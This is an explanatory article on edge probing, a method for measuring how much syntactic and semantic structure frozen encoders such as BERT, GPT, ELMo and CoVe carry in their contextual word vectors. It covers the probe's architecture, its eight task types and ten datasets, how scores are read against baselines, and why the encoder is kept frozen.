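# Edge probing: reading sentence structure from a frozen transformer encoder

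## What is a contextual word vector, and why train a classifier on it?

Edge probing is a method for measuring how much grammatical and semantic structure can be read from the word vectors of a pretrained language network. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method and tested it on four networks, including Google's BERT and OpenAI's first GPT. The experimenter runs a sentence through the network, keeps only the vectors for one or two marked stretches of the sentence, and trains a small classifier to predict a label from them, such as that a stretch is a verb phrase or that one noun is the subject of a particular verb. The network's own weights stay fixed. Edge probing combines two earlier ideas, contextual word vectors and probing classifiers, and its results are hard to interpret without understanding both.

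### From words to vectors

A language program first splits text into tokens. *Contextual Word Representations* (Smith, 2019) distinguishes a word token, which is one occurrence of a word at one place in a text, from a word type, which is the word in the abstract. Smith's example, "A word token is a word observed in a piece of text", has thirteen tokens, counting the full stop, but only eleven types, because "word" and lower-case "a" each occur twice.

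Many networks, including BERT and GPT, split text into subwords, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 pieces. A common word is usually a single piece, and a rare word is split into several, so no word is completely unknown. But linguists annotate words and phrases, so anyone comparing their annotations with a network's output must first match the subwords to words.

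Each token then receives a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. For some years, each word type usually had a single vector, computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors, so what a program learns about "peas" carries over in part to "sprouts". The weakness is that a word has the same vector however it is used.

*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the network ELMo, illustrates this with the word "play". In GloVe, a widely used set of fixed vectors, the nearest neighbours of "play" include "game", "players" and "football", so the vector is closest to the sporting sense. "Play" has the same GloVe vector in two of the paper's example sentences, "Chico Ruiz made a spectacular play on Alusik's grounder" and "Olivia De Havilland signed to do a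 Broadway play for Garson". A classifier whose only input is that vector must give the same answer for both, however it is trained, so it will get at least one wrong whenever the right answers differ.

A contextual vector is a token's vector after the network has mixed in information from the rest of the sentence. ELMo produces different vectors for "play" in a sentence about baseball and "play" in a sentence about Broadway. When Peters and colleagues searched a collection of other sentences for the nearest match to each vector, the match for the baseball "play" came from a sentence about a young ballplayer, and the match for the Broadway "play" came from a sentence about actors and their roles.

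### How an encoder mixes in the context

The network that does this is an encoder, which turns a sentence into one vector per token at each of its layers. Layer 0, the embedding layer, is essentially a lookup table from subwords to vectors. BERT also adds a vector for the token's position and another for which of two input sentences it belongs to, but neither depends on the neighbouring words. Each higher layer takes the vectors from the layer below and computes a new one for every token. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a smaller model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and a larger one with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Counting layer 0, the smaller model produces 13 vectors per token, or 130 for a ten-token sentence, and a researcher can examine any of them.

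BERT and GPT are transformers, which mix information between tokens through self-attention. For each token, a layer computes a weight for every token it can attend to, based on how well their vectors match under a learned comparison. The token's new vector draws on the weighted average of those tokens' transformed vectors. ELMo, an older design, uses one recurrent network to process the sentence from left to right and another to process it from right to left, then joins their outputs.

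BERT and GPT differ mainly in which words are "within reach". BERT is bidirectional, so its vector for "play" can draw on words on both sides. GPT is a left-to-right model and gives every later token a weight of zero. In the baseball sentence, "grounder" best settles the sense of "play" but comes after it, so GPT's vector for "play" cannot reflect it at any layer. In the other sentence, "Broadway" comes before "play", so GPT can use it. Devlin and colleagues note that the literature often reserves the name "encoder" for bidirectional models and calls left-to-right models, which can generate text, "decoders". Tenney and colleagues call both "encoders", which is convenient for probing because a probe needs only a vector for each token.

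The two kinds also differ in their training. GPT learns to predict the next token. This task would be trivial for a bidirectional network, which would already have that token in its input, so BERT learns to fill in blanks instead. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the procedure: it picks 15% of the tokens at random, replaces most of them with a blank marker, and adjusts the weights until the network predicts the originals well. Finding grammar in the vectors is interesting because neither task uses grammatical labels.

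### What a probe is

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a linguistic label from an encoder's vectors. *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure in three steps: train the encoder on its own task, use it to produce word vectors, and train a classifier on those vectors for another task. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) uses f_l(x) for the vectors that the encoder produces from a sentence x at layer l, and g for the probe, which maps f_l(x) to a property z, such as part of speech.

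If the probe labels tokens in new sentences correctly far more often than guessing would, and the vector is its only input, then the vectors must carry information about the label. The vectors of nouns, for example, must differ in some regular way from those of verbs. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) argue in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* that if a *simple* model can predict a property from the vector alone, it is reasonable to conclude that the vector encodes it.

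A classifier's failure is harder to interpret than its success. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) assumed that if no classifier can predict a property from a vector, the property is not in the vector, or at least not in a useful form. Liu and colleagues say that the information may be missing or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

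How weak depends on the type of classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

As a made-up example, suppose the vector is (2, −1, 0.5), the weights are (1, 0.5, −2) and the bias is 0.2. The weighted sum plus the bias is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.2 = 0.7. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns this into a probability of about 0.67, so the answer is yes because the probability is above one half. When there are several possible labels, each label has its own weights.

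A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, has at least one hidden layer between its input and output. It computes many weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero, and combines the results into an answer. This lets it identify some labels that a single weighted sum can't, such as one that applies to a token exactly when one of two numbers is high and the other is low.

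A linear probe and an MLP can score very differently on vectors from the same encoder. Liu and colleagues probed ELMo for grammatical errors, where the task is to mark the words in learners' English that need correction. The linear probe scored 29.37 out of 100 and the MLP 47.45. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) records the standing worry that larger probes may learn the task themselves from the training labels, in which case a high score is weaker evidence of what the encoder's vectors hold. The worry applies to edge probing too, because Tenney and colleagues chose an MLP.

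### Reading a score

Edge probing reports its scores as F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the probe's positive answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true cases that the probe finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test set has 10 noun phrases, and a probe labels 8 items as noun phrases, 6 of them correctly. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and recall is 6/10, or 0.60. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.90/1.35, or about 0.667, usually written 66.7. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value, so a probe can't score well by labeling everything a noun phrase.

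Plain accuracy would be misleading because the edge probing classifier makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label. With 50 labels and one right answer, a probe that always predicted no would be 98% accurate without ever identifying the right label. Tenney and colleagues pool the counts over all labels before computing F1, so frequent labels affect the score more than rare ones.

A score still means little by itself. Belinkov gives the example of a probe that reaches 87.8, which could be high or low depending on what one could have scored without the encoder. The crudest baseline is to always predict the most common label. A more informative one is to train the same probe on vectors that contain no context, either fixed word vectors or the encoder's own layer 0. A third is to train it on vectors from a random encoder, a network of the same design with untrained weights, because a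 probe can find a good deal even in randomly mixed word vectors.

Part-of-speech tagging shows how much this can affect the interpretation of a probe's accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained linear probes on newspaper text and reached 96.95% accuracy with the best layer of BERT's smaller version, compared with 90.49% with GloVe vectors. Most English words have one dominant part of speech, so a probe can get nine in ten right just by learning which tag goes with which word. Context accounts for the other six and a half points. It removes about two thirds of the errors, but its contribution is much smaller than one might infer from the 97% accuracy alone.

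The comparison is less impressive for word senses, which the "play" example was meant to illustrate. Peters and colleagues averaged ELMo's vectors for each sense of a word in a labelled corpus, then gave each new token the sense with the nearest average. This reached an F1 of 69.0. Always choosing the first sense listed in the dictionary WordNet, regardless of the sentence, reached 65.9. The best specialised system in their comparison reached 70.1, so ELMo achieved most of that system's improvement over the WordNet baseline, but the improvement was only 4.2 points.

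Comparisons between encoders also need care. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT averaged 75.0 and the smaller BERT model averaged 84.1, and they took the gap as a sign that bidirectional context is crucial. But BERT had also trained on about four times as much text, and GPT was the only model trained entirely on lower-case text, which makes names harder to recognise. Comparing GPT with ELMo is more useful, because ELMo uses context from both sides of a word but trained on about as many tokens as GPT. ELMo averaged 81.6. The amount of text cannot explain its lead over GPT, though the kind of text (news for ELMo, books for GPT) and the design of the network still might.

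### Probing before 2019

Belinkov traces the practice to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties they held. Researchers soon turned to encoders that compress a whole sentence into a single vector. Adi and colleagues tested such vectors for three elementary properties: the sentence's length, whether a given word occurred in it, and which of two words came first. Classifiers identified word order with 91% accuracy from a recurrent network's vectors, compared with 50% by chance. They reached 70% from a plain average of the word vectors, even though averaging discards word order. Adi and colleagues suggest that some words tend to precede others in English, so a classifier can often infer the order from which words are present.

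Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in _What you can cram into a single $&!#* vector_, widened the range to ten tasks, including predicting the depth of the syntax tree, the tense of the main verb and whether its subject is singular or plural. They kept the target verbs in the test sentences out of the training sentences so that a probe could not memorize them. A classifier that used only word counts still got the tense right 77.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Verbs in the same sentence usually share a tense, and in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb had the same tense as the majority of the verbs. A probe could therefore do well even if the vector did not encode which verb was the main one.

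Other researchers probed single tokens. Belinkov and colleagues took encoders from translation systems and trained an MLP to predict each word's part of speech and its morphology (features such as number and gender that show in the word's form). Vectors from layer 1 gave better part-of-speech predictions than the context-free vectors of layer 0 or the vectors of layer 2, even though the second layer improved the translations. They suggested that lower layers specialise in the form of words and higher ones in meaning. Peters and colleagues found a similar order in ELMo, where a linear probe predicted part of speech with 97.3% accuracy from the first layer and 96.8% from the second.

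Tenney and colleagues saw a gap between these two lines of work. A sentence vector pools information from the whole sentence, so if a probe can predict tense from it, we can't tell whether the information came from the verb or from hints scattered over the sentence, as happened with the word counts. Token probes avoid that problem, but most classified one word at a time, and much of sentence structure consists of relations between words. In "Mary pushed John", Mary is the pusher only in relation to "pushed". If the names are swapped, "Mary" is still a singular noun that refers to a person, but she is now the one pushed. Belinkov had probed pairs of words for grammatical dependencies in his 2018 dissertation, and others had looked at phrases, but no single test could be applied in the same way to a word, a phrase or a pair of phrases and cover meaning as well as grammar.

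## How does edge probing test for sentence structure?

Edge probing turns many kinds of linguistic annotation into the same task of predicting the label for a span or a pair of spans in a sentence. A span is a run of consecutive tokens, which Tenney and colleagues write as [i, j), counting tokens from zero and stopping just before token j. In their example, "I eat strawberry ice cream", the verb "eat" is the span [1, 2) and "strawberry ice cream" is [2, 5). The label for this pair is the semantic role A1, which here means the thing eaten. The probe has to predict this label using only the vectors for those four words, not the vector for "I".

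### Turning annotations into edges

Edge probing represents a sentence as a list of tokens T = [t₀, t₁, …, tₙ] and a labeled edge as {s⁽¹⁾, s⁽²⁾, L}, where s⁽¹⁾ and s⁽²⁾ are spans of tokens and L is a set of zero or more labels from a task-specific list. The word "edge" comes from graph theory, where it means a line joining two points. If the phrases of a sentence are points, then a relation such as "is the subject of" is an edge between two of them. Some labels, such as "noun phrase", apply to a single phrase, so their edges are unary and have no s⁽²⁾.

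Almost any annotation tied to spans can take this form. jiant's *Edge Probing*, the guide to the software behind the experiments, uses the example "Ian ate strawberry ice cream". The syntax tree becomes a list of labeled spans, in which [0, 5) is a clause, [1, 5) a verb phrase and [2, 5) a noun phrase. The semantic roles become labeled pairs of spans. The pair "ate" and "Ian" has the label A0, for the eater, and the pair "ate" and "strawberry ice cream" has the label A1.

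Human annotators mark the spans, which researchers call gold spans. A parser must identify "strawberry ice cream" as a phrase before labeling it, whereas the probe only has to label it. This makes the probe's task easier, which affects what a probe can miss and makes its scores not comparable with those of parsers. Tenney and colleagues accepted that limitation because they wanted to isolate individual phenomena and use a single metric throughout.

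The probe also predicts each edge independently, so it can label both "Ian" and "strawberry ice cream" as the eater, or predict that A and B are the same person, and B and C, but not A and C. A working language system would need to rule out such contradictions, but a probe doesn't, because its purpose is to measure how much information the vectors contain about each edge separately. A step that reconciled the predictions would add information that didn't come from the vectors.

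### Combining the encoder's layers

Suppose the encoder is the smaller BERT model and each of the five words in "I eat strawberry ice cream" is a single subword. BERT then produces 65 vectors for the sentence, 13 per token, each with 768 numbers. The probe takes one vector per token, and Tenney and colleagues compared two ways of getting it.

The simpler way, called "cat", concatenates the vectors from the top layer and the embedding layer. If h₀ is a token's embedding and h₁₂ is its top-layer vector, the result is [h₁₂; h₀], which has 1,536 numbers. The probe doesn't receive the vectors from the layers in between, so if a middle layer holds the clearest information about semantic roles, the probe can use only what remains of it in the top layer.

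The alternative, "mix", is scalar mixing, a learned weighted average of the vectors from all layers. Peters and colleagues introduced it for ELMo, and Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, give the version for a transformer. For one token and 12 layers it is:

e = γ(s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s₁₂h₁₂)

The weights s₀ to s₁₂ are positive and add up to 1. They come from 13 trainable numbers, a₀ to a₁₂, through the softmax function:

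s_ℓ = exp(a_ℓ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(a₁) + … + exp(a₁₂))

If all the a's are equal, each layer has a weight of 1/13, or about 0.077. If training raises one of them to 2 and leaves the rest at 0, that layer's weight rises to about 0.38 and each of the others falls to about 0.05. The remaining number, γ, scales the whole vector. Peters and colleagues found this scaling important in practice for getting the training to work.

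Scalar mixing adds only 14 trainable numbers for the smaller BERT model and 26 for the larger one, and the mixed vector is as long as a single layer's, 768 or 1,024. Although these numbers act on the encoder's layers, they belong to the probe, which learns them along with its other weights, separately for each task. The same mixing weights apply to every token in every sentence, so a probe can't draw mainly on layer 3 for "eat" and on layer 9 for "cream".

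Both methods include the embedding layer. The lexical baseline is the same probe trained on that layer alone, so a probe on the full encoder receives the baseline's input plus the output of the higher layers. If the full-encoder probe scores higher, the difference is attributable to those higher layers.

The other encoders fit the same scheme. ELMo has three layers to mix, whose vectors have 1,024 numbers each, and GPT has the same dimensions as the smaller BERT. The fourth encoder in the experiments was CoVe, the input side of a recurrent network that translates English into German. Its vectors have 900 numbers: 300 from reading the sentence left to right, 300 from reading it right to left, and 300 from GloVe.

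### From token vectors to span vectors

The next step is a projection, which shortens each token's vector to 256 numbers:

e⁽ᵏ⁾ = A⁽ᵏ⁾e + b⁽ᵏ⁾

A⁽ᵏ⁾ is a table of learned weights, and b⁽ᵏ⁾ is a list of 256 learned constants. The superscript k is 1 for the first span and 2 for the second. Each span has its own projection, so the probe can extract different information from "eat" as a predicate than from "strawberry ice cream" as an argument. With input vectors of 768 numbers, A⁽ᵏ⁾ has 256 × 768 = 196,608 weights. Adding the 256 constants gives 196,864 parameters for each projection, or 393,728 for both.

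One purpose of the projection is to make encoders of different widths comparable, since the parts of the probe after it are the same size for every encoder. But the projection itself is larger for wider encoders. The larger BERT's vectors have 1,024 numbers, so each projection needs 262,400 parameters, a third more than the smaller model's. When one encoder outscores another, their probes therefore usually differ slightly too.

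After the projection, "eat" is one vector of 256 numbers and "strawberry ice cream" is three. Spans vary in length but the classifier needs an input of fixed size, so the probe pools each span into one vector. It multiplies each projected vector by a learned list of weights to get a score z for the token, applies a softmax to the scores within the span, and uses the results to take a weighted sum:

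r = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₘeₘ, where αᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Suppose the scores for "strawberry", "ice" and "cream" are 1, 0 and 2. The weights are then about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67, so two thirds of the span's vector comes from "cream". For a one-word span such as "eat", the only weight is 1, so pooling leaves its vector unchanged.

This method comes from Lee, He and colleagues (2017), in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution*, whose system decides which phrases in a document refer to the same thing. Earlier systems relied on a parser to find the central word of each phrase, called its head. Lee and colleagues instead let the network learn how heavily to weight each word, and the learned weights correlated strongly with traditional heads. Edge probing keeps only the weighted sum, whereas their span vectors also included the contextual vectors of the first and last words and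 a feature for the span's length.

### Why the context must come from the encoder

So far, the probe has processed each token's vector separately and then added up the vectors inside each span, using none from outside the spans. The numbers i and j only select which vectors to pool. The probe does not receive them as input, so it has no direct information about how far apart the spans are or which comes first. Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors inside the spans.

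In the earlier example, the probe predicts whether Mary is the pusher in "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary" from a vector for "pushed" and a vector for "Mary". GloVe vectors would be identical in both sentences, as they were for the two senses of "play", so the probe would give the same answer twice and be wrong once. Contextual vectors can differ because the encoder has mixed other words into the vector for "Mary", and a probe that answers correctly both times uses that difference.

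Even within a span, the probe can detect word order only if the encoder's vectors contain that information, because the probe combines them with a weighted sum, which is the same in any order. With context-free vectors, it can't distinguish "the brand is global" from "is the brand global", although a treebank labels the first as a statement and the second as a question.

The probe can still guess well without any context. For example, if "Mary" is the pusher in most of the training sentences, the probe can learn to favour that answer. The lexical baseline measures how accurate such guesses are.

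### From span vectors to labels

The probe now joins the two pooled vectors end to end, which gives 512 numbers for the pair "eat" and "strawberry ice cream". A task with only one span has 256. These numbers pass through a two-layer MLP and then an output layer with one sigmoid per label:

P(label ℓ) = σ(Wh + b)_ℓ

Here h is the MLP's output, W and b are learned weights and constants, and σ is the sigmoid function. Semantic roles have 66 labels, so the probe computes 66 probabilities. On a poster about the method, Tenney and colleagues show the first four values of the correct answer for this example as 0, 1, 0, 0, which means that A1 applies and A0, A2 and A3 do not.

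The probe uses a separate sigmoid for each label, so it can assign high probabilities to several labels at once, or to none. One of the tasks requires this because an argument can have many properties at the same time. A softmax over all the labels, the usual choice for semantic roles, would make their probabilities add up to 1, so one label could gain only if others lost. Separate sigmoids also allow a researcher to score a single label, or a group of labels, without retraining.

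Rudinger, Teichert and colleagues (2018) had built a similar classifier in *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling*. It joins the vectors of a verb and one of its arguments and computes a separate yes-or-no score for each property. They trained their recurrent encoder together with the classifier, whereas edge probing trains only the probe.

Training minimises binary cross-entropy, which penalises the probe for each label according to how little probability it gave the right answer. If y is 1 for a correct label and 0 for an incorrect one, and p is the probe's probability, the cost of one edge is:

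cost = −Σ [y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose there are only four labels, A0 to A3, with predicted probabilities of 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, and A1 is correct. The loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.05, or about 0.49. If the probability for A1 were 0.2 instead, its term would rise from 0.22 to 1.61 and the total to about 1.87. The training procedure traces the loss back through the MLP, the pooling weights, the projections and the mixing weights, and adjusts each slightly to reduce the loss.

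Tenney and colleagues used the same settings for nearly every task. They trained the probes with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, using an initial learning rate of 0.0001 and batches of 32 sentences. They tested each probe on a separate validation set every 1,000 steps (every 100 for the three smallest datasets), halved the learning rate after five tests without improvement, and stopped after twenty. By jiant's estimate, a probe for one of the small tasks trains in about four minutes on a K80, a graphics processor that was already old in 2019.

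### Matching spans to subwords

The annotators and the encoder rarely divide a sentence in the same way, so the spans need translating before any of this can start. Tenney and colleagues illustrate the problem with "I don't like pineapples." The annotated corpus splits it into "I", "do", "n't", "like", "pineapples" and the full stop, which makes "pineapples" the span [4, 5). The tokenizer for CoVe splits "n't" into two pieces, which moves "pineapples" to [5, 6). A subword tokenizer might keep "n't" whole but split the noun into "pinea" and "pples", so that the span becomes [4, 6). (The paper prints this last one as [5, 7), which is a miscount.)

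To convert the spans, the software joins the encoder's tokens into a string and aligns it with the original text, byte by byte. It picks the alignment that needs the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions to turn one string into the other, a count called the Levenshtein distance. It then uses the alignment to find which of the encoder's tokens overlap with the tokens in the original span. The new span runs from the first overlapping token to the last.

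A span can grow slightly when it is mapped onto the encoder's tokens. If an encoder's tokenizer kept "don't" as one token, a span covering only "n't" would expand to include "do". More often, one annotated word becomes several subwords and the pooling step combines them into one representation, so even part-of-speech tagging, where each span is a single word, needs pooling.

### Tasks with one span

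The ten datasets cover eight types of task, because two of the types have two datasets each. Five come from OntoNotes 5.0, a large corpus in which the same sentences have several layers of annotation. The figures below are from jiant, which corrects several errors in the paper's appendix. For example, the appendix lists 248,000 training pairs for OntoNotes coreference, but the correct number is 207,830.

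| Task | Spans | Corpus | Labels | Training targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 1 | OntoNotes | 48 | 2,070,382 |
| Constituents | 1 | OntoNotes | 30 | 1,851,590 |
| Named entities | 1 | OntoNotes | 18 | 128,738 |
| Dependencies | 2 | English Web Treebank | 49 | 203,919 |
| Semantic roles | 2 | OntoNotes | 66 | 598,983 |
| Proto-roles (SPR1) | 2 | Penn Treebank | 18 | 7,611 |
| Proto-roles (SPR2) | 2 | English Web Treebank | 20 | 4,925 |
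| Coreference | 2 | OntoNotes | 2 | 207,830 |
| Coreference (Winograd-style) | 2 | Definite Pronoun Resolution | 2 | 1,787 |
| Relations | 2 | SemEval-2010 Task 8 | 19 | 6,851 |

Each target is one edge, so a single sentence can contribute dozens of targets. The part-of-speech probe has more than a thousand times as many training targets as the Winograd-style probe.

In part-of-speech tagging, the span is a single word and the label is its grammatical category. For example, "brand" is a noun in "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand". The probe needs context mainly for ambiguous words such as "play", which is a noun after "a" and a verb after "they". Even then, the adjacent word is often enough to determine the label.

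Constituent labeling extends this to whole phrases. In the same sentence, "is a global brand" is a verb phrase. A single word in the span often reveals the label, but not always, since "the brand that is global" also contains "is" and is a noun phrase. The encoder mainly provides information about how the words inside the span fit together. Because the annotators have already marked where the phrase begins and ends, the probe needs relatively little information from outside it.

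Named entity labeling assigns a type, such as person, location or organization, to names and similar expressions. In the example sentence, "Disney" is an organization. A name often has a usual type that a probe can memorize, so the exceptions are more informative. The later BERT paper by Tenney and colleagues includes one, a sentence about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs". Toronto is normally a place, but here it is a team, and only the words outside the span show that.

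### Grammatical relations and semantic roles

Dependency labeling identifies the grammatical relation between a word, which is the first span, and its syntactic head, the word it depends on, which is the second. In "Atmosphere is always fun", the pair "atmosphere" and "fun" has the label nsubj, for nominal subject. The head is "fun" rather than "is" because the annotation scheme, Universal Dependencies, treats the verb "to be" in such sentences as a dependent of the word it links to the subject. Each word has one head, so each token has exactly one target. The sentences come from the English Web Treebank, a collection of web text with grammatical annotation, because OntoNotes does not include dependencies.

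Here too the two words alone often aren't enough, since "Mary" can be the subject or the object of "pushed". The words can also be far apart, so researchers can measure how scores change with distance.

Semantic role labeling identifies who did what to whom. The first span is a predicate, usually a verb, and the second is one of its arguments. In "Mary pushed John", Mary has the role ARG0 (or A0), the agent, and John has ARG1 (or A1), the patient. Roles often match grammatical relations, but not always. In "Mary was pushed by John", Mary is the grammatical subject but has the role ARG1. The probe needs information about how the verb and the phrase are connected, and whether the verb is active or passive. It doesn't receive the word "was" unless that word is inside a span.

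The 66 role labels fall into three groups. Six are core roles such as ARG0 and ARG1, with 411,469 training targets, and 21 are non-core roles such as purpose, cause and negation, with 170,220. The other 39, with only 17,294 targets, are for arguments that refer back to another argument or continue one after an interruption. Tenney and colleagues leave these 39 out of the reported scores. Each training example is one predicate with its arguments, so a sentence with three verbs appears three times. As a result, the task has 253,070 training examples, although OntoNotes has only 115,812 training sentences.

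### Proto-roles

A label such as "agent" combines several properties. The agent of an action usually causes it, intends it and is aware of it, but these properties can occur separately. In 1991, the linguist David Dowty proposed treating agent and patient as bundles of properties, which he called proto-roles. In semantic proto-role labeling (SPR), annotators judge the properties one at a time.

Rudinger and colleagues illustrate this with "The cat ate the rat". The cat, unlike the rat, caused the eating and chose to take part in it. Both were aware of the eating and changed as a result, but only the cat still existed afterwards. As in semantic role labeling, the spans are a predicate and an argument, but several labels can be right at once. One of jiant's examples comes from a sentence that begins "The main reason is". The spans are "is" and "The main reason", and five properties apply, including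 that the reason existed before, during and after the situation described.

This task depends less on grammar than the previous ones. Sentence structure can show that the rat is the thing eaten, but not that being eaten ends a rat's existence. That information has to come from what the encoder has learned about eating, or from the probe's training examples. The yes-or-no labels are also somewhat arbitrary, because annotators rated each property on a five-point scale. In the version Rudinger and colleagues describe, a rating above 3 counts as yes.

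The two SPR datasets use different text and were annotated under different conditions. SPR1 consists of *Wall Street Journal* sentences from the Penn Treebank, labeled for 18 properties by a single annotator whose judgments had agreed well with other people's in pilot studies. Its creators also filtered out some constructions, such as certain embedded clauses, which Rudinger and colleagues suggest may have made the dataset easier. SPR2 uses web text and, according to *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling* (2019), has two sets of annotations for each item and a revised list of 14 properties. A probe that does well on both datasets is therefore less likely to depend on one annotator's habits or on the style of financial news.

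Edge probing's copy of SPR2 has 20 labels rather than 14, probably because it includes sentences from a pilot round. Its 2,793 sentences match the size of the release that contains the pilot data. SPR1 and SPR2 are both small, with 7,611 and 4,925 training targets, and each target requires 18 separate decisions in SPR1 and 20 in SPR2.

### Coreference

Two expressions corefer if they refer to the same person, thing or event. In "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand", "Disney" and "it" corefer. The probe is given two spans, each a referring expression, or mention, and has to decide whether they corefer. The words alone can rule out some pairs, such as "she" and "the companies", but a pronoun like "it" has almost no content of its own. Its vector helps the probe only to the extent that the encoder has added information about what the pronoun refers to.

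OntoNotes marks only the pairs that corefer, and a probe trained on those alone could succeed by always predicting "coreferent". Tenney and colleagues therefore made negative examples from every pair of mentions that the annotators had not marked as coreferent. Suppose a sentence mentions Ann twice and Bob twice. The four mentions form six pairs, of which two corefer and four become negative examples. Any link the annotators missed also becomes a negative example, which adds some noise. The published score is the F1 for the "coreferent" label only, so correctly rejecting the many obvious mismatches does not directly raise it.

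The other coreference dataset is deliberately hard and uses Winograd schemas, sentences whose grammar leaves a pronoun ambiguous. In "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", "they" could grammatically refer to the characters or the audiences. Readers choose the characters because entertaining people is a way to make them happy. The dataset pairs "they" with "characters" (true) and with "audiences" (false), so the two answers are equally common overall. In OntoNotes, a probe can often succeed with clues such as number, gender and distance. Those clues help much less with Winograd schemas, so the two scores together give some idea of how much information the encoder provides beyond them.

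This set, from a 2012 collection called Definite Pronoun Resolution, is tiny. It has 958 training sentences with 1,787 pairs, less than a hundredth of the OntoNotes number, and 949 test pairs. With the smaller BERT and scalar mixing, the two projections alone have about 220 parameters for every training pair. The early-stopping rule lets training continue for twenty validation tests without improvement, 100 steps apart, which amounts to about 67 passes through the training set. Results vary a good deal from run to run. Tenney and colleagues trained five probes, each on a random 80% of the data, and averaged their scores, but the 95% confidence interval was still about ±3 points, and ±6 for the larger BERT. Small differences on this task are therefore very weak evidence that one encoder is better than another.

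### Relations between things in the world

In relation classification, the two spans are nouns and the label is a real-world relation between the things they stand for. In "The burst has been caused by water hammer pressure", the pressure is the cause and the burst is the effect. Hendrickx, Kim and colleagues (2019) built the dataset for a 2010 competition and describe it in *SemEval-2010 Task 8*. It has nine relations, including Cause-Effect, Content-Container and Component-Whole. Each relation can run in either direction, which makes 18 labels, and Other is the 19th.

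Two of their examples show why the nouns alone are not enough to identify the relation. In "When I came, the apples were already put in the basket", the apples are the contents of the basket. In "Then, the apples were quickly put in the basket", they are moving towards it, so the relation is Entity-Destination. The nouns and verb are the same in both sentences, and the difference lies in "already" and "quickly", which are outside the spans. In other sentences, a single word such as "caused" nearly determines the relation. If the encoder has mixed that word into the vector for either noun, the probe may need little else.

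Hendrickx and colleagues also limited what the task can test by requiring both nouns to be in the same clause and excluding pronouns and proper names. They collected around 1,200 sentences for each relation by searching the web for typical phrasings, which made some of the sentences rather uniform. Many of the containers, for example, are boxes or suitcases. Annotators' initial agreement ranged from 58% for Entity-Origin to 96% for Content-Container. They then discussed the disagreements and dropped the examples they could not settle, so the final labels are cleaner than those figures suggest, but the remaining examples are less representative of ordinary text. Of the 8,000 training sentences, each with exactly one target, edge probing keeps 6,851 for training and sets aside 1,149 for validation.

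## What does freezing the encoder prevent, and what does it leave open?

Freezing the encoder stops it from learning the probing task. Its vectors stay the same throughout the probe's training, so none of the information in them comes from the probe's labels. The probe still learns the task, however. The semantic role probe, for example, trains on almost 600,000 labeled pairs, and its score depends on what it learns from them as well as on what BERT learned in pretraining.

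### Where the gradients stop

A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Each training step moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The software computes gradients backwards from the loss because an early weight's effect depends on everything after it. In edge probing, this backward pass goes through the probe and stops at the mixing weights because the encoder is frozen. If the encoder were not frozen, the pass would continue through BERT's layers to the embeddings, and each training step would also adjust the smaller BERT model's 110 million weights.

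A made-up example with two layers shows the difference. Suppose the vectors for "eat" are h₀ = (1, 0) and h₁ = (0, 1), the mixing weights s₀ and s₁ are both 0.5, and γ is 1. The mixed vector e is then (0.5, 0.5). Suppose also that the gradient of the loss with respect to e is g = (0.2, −0.4), so the loss would fall if the first number were lower and the second higher. The gradient for each of the trainable numbers behind the mixing weights is:

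∂loss/∂a_ℓ = γ s_ℓ g · (h_ℓ − h̄), where h̄ = s₀h₀ + s₁h₁

This comes to 0.15 for a₀ and −0.15 for a₁. The training step therefore lowers a₀ and raises a₁, which shifts weight towards layer 1. But h₀ and h₁ don't change, so the mixture can only move along the line between them and be scaled by γ.

In an unfrozen encoder, h₁ would have its own gradient, γs₁g = (0.1, −0.2). The backward pass would carry it into the weights that produced h₁, and the training step would change those weights to give "eat" a vector that the probe could classify more easily. After enough steps, the encoder could produce vectors that separate the semantic roles even if pretraining had taught it nothing about them.

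Tenney and colleagues count ELMo's mixing weights as part of the encoder, and so describe them as the one exception to its fixed weights. The exception is small because the mixing weights can favour a layer where the labels are easier to read but can't add anything to it. The "cat" method has no mixing weights, so its backward pass ends at the projections.

### What an unfrozen encoder does to its vectors

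People normally use BERT by fine-tuning it, which means continuing to train its weights on a labeled task. In their later paper on BERT, Tenney and colleagues say they froze the encoder because they wanted to study the representations of language it had learned in pretraining, and an unfrozen encoder could change those representations to suit the probing task.

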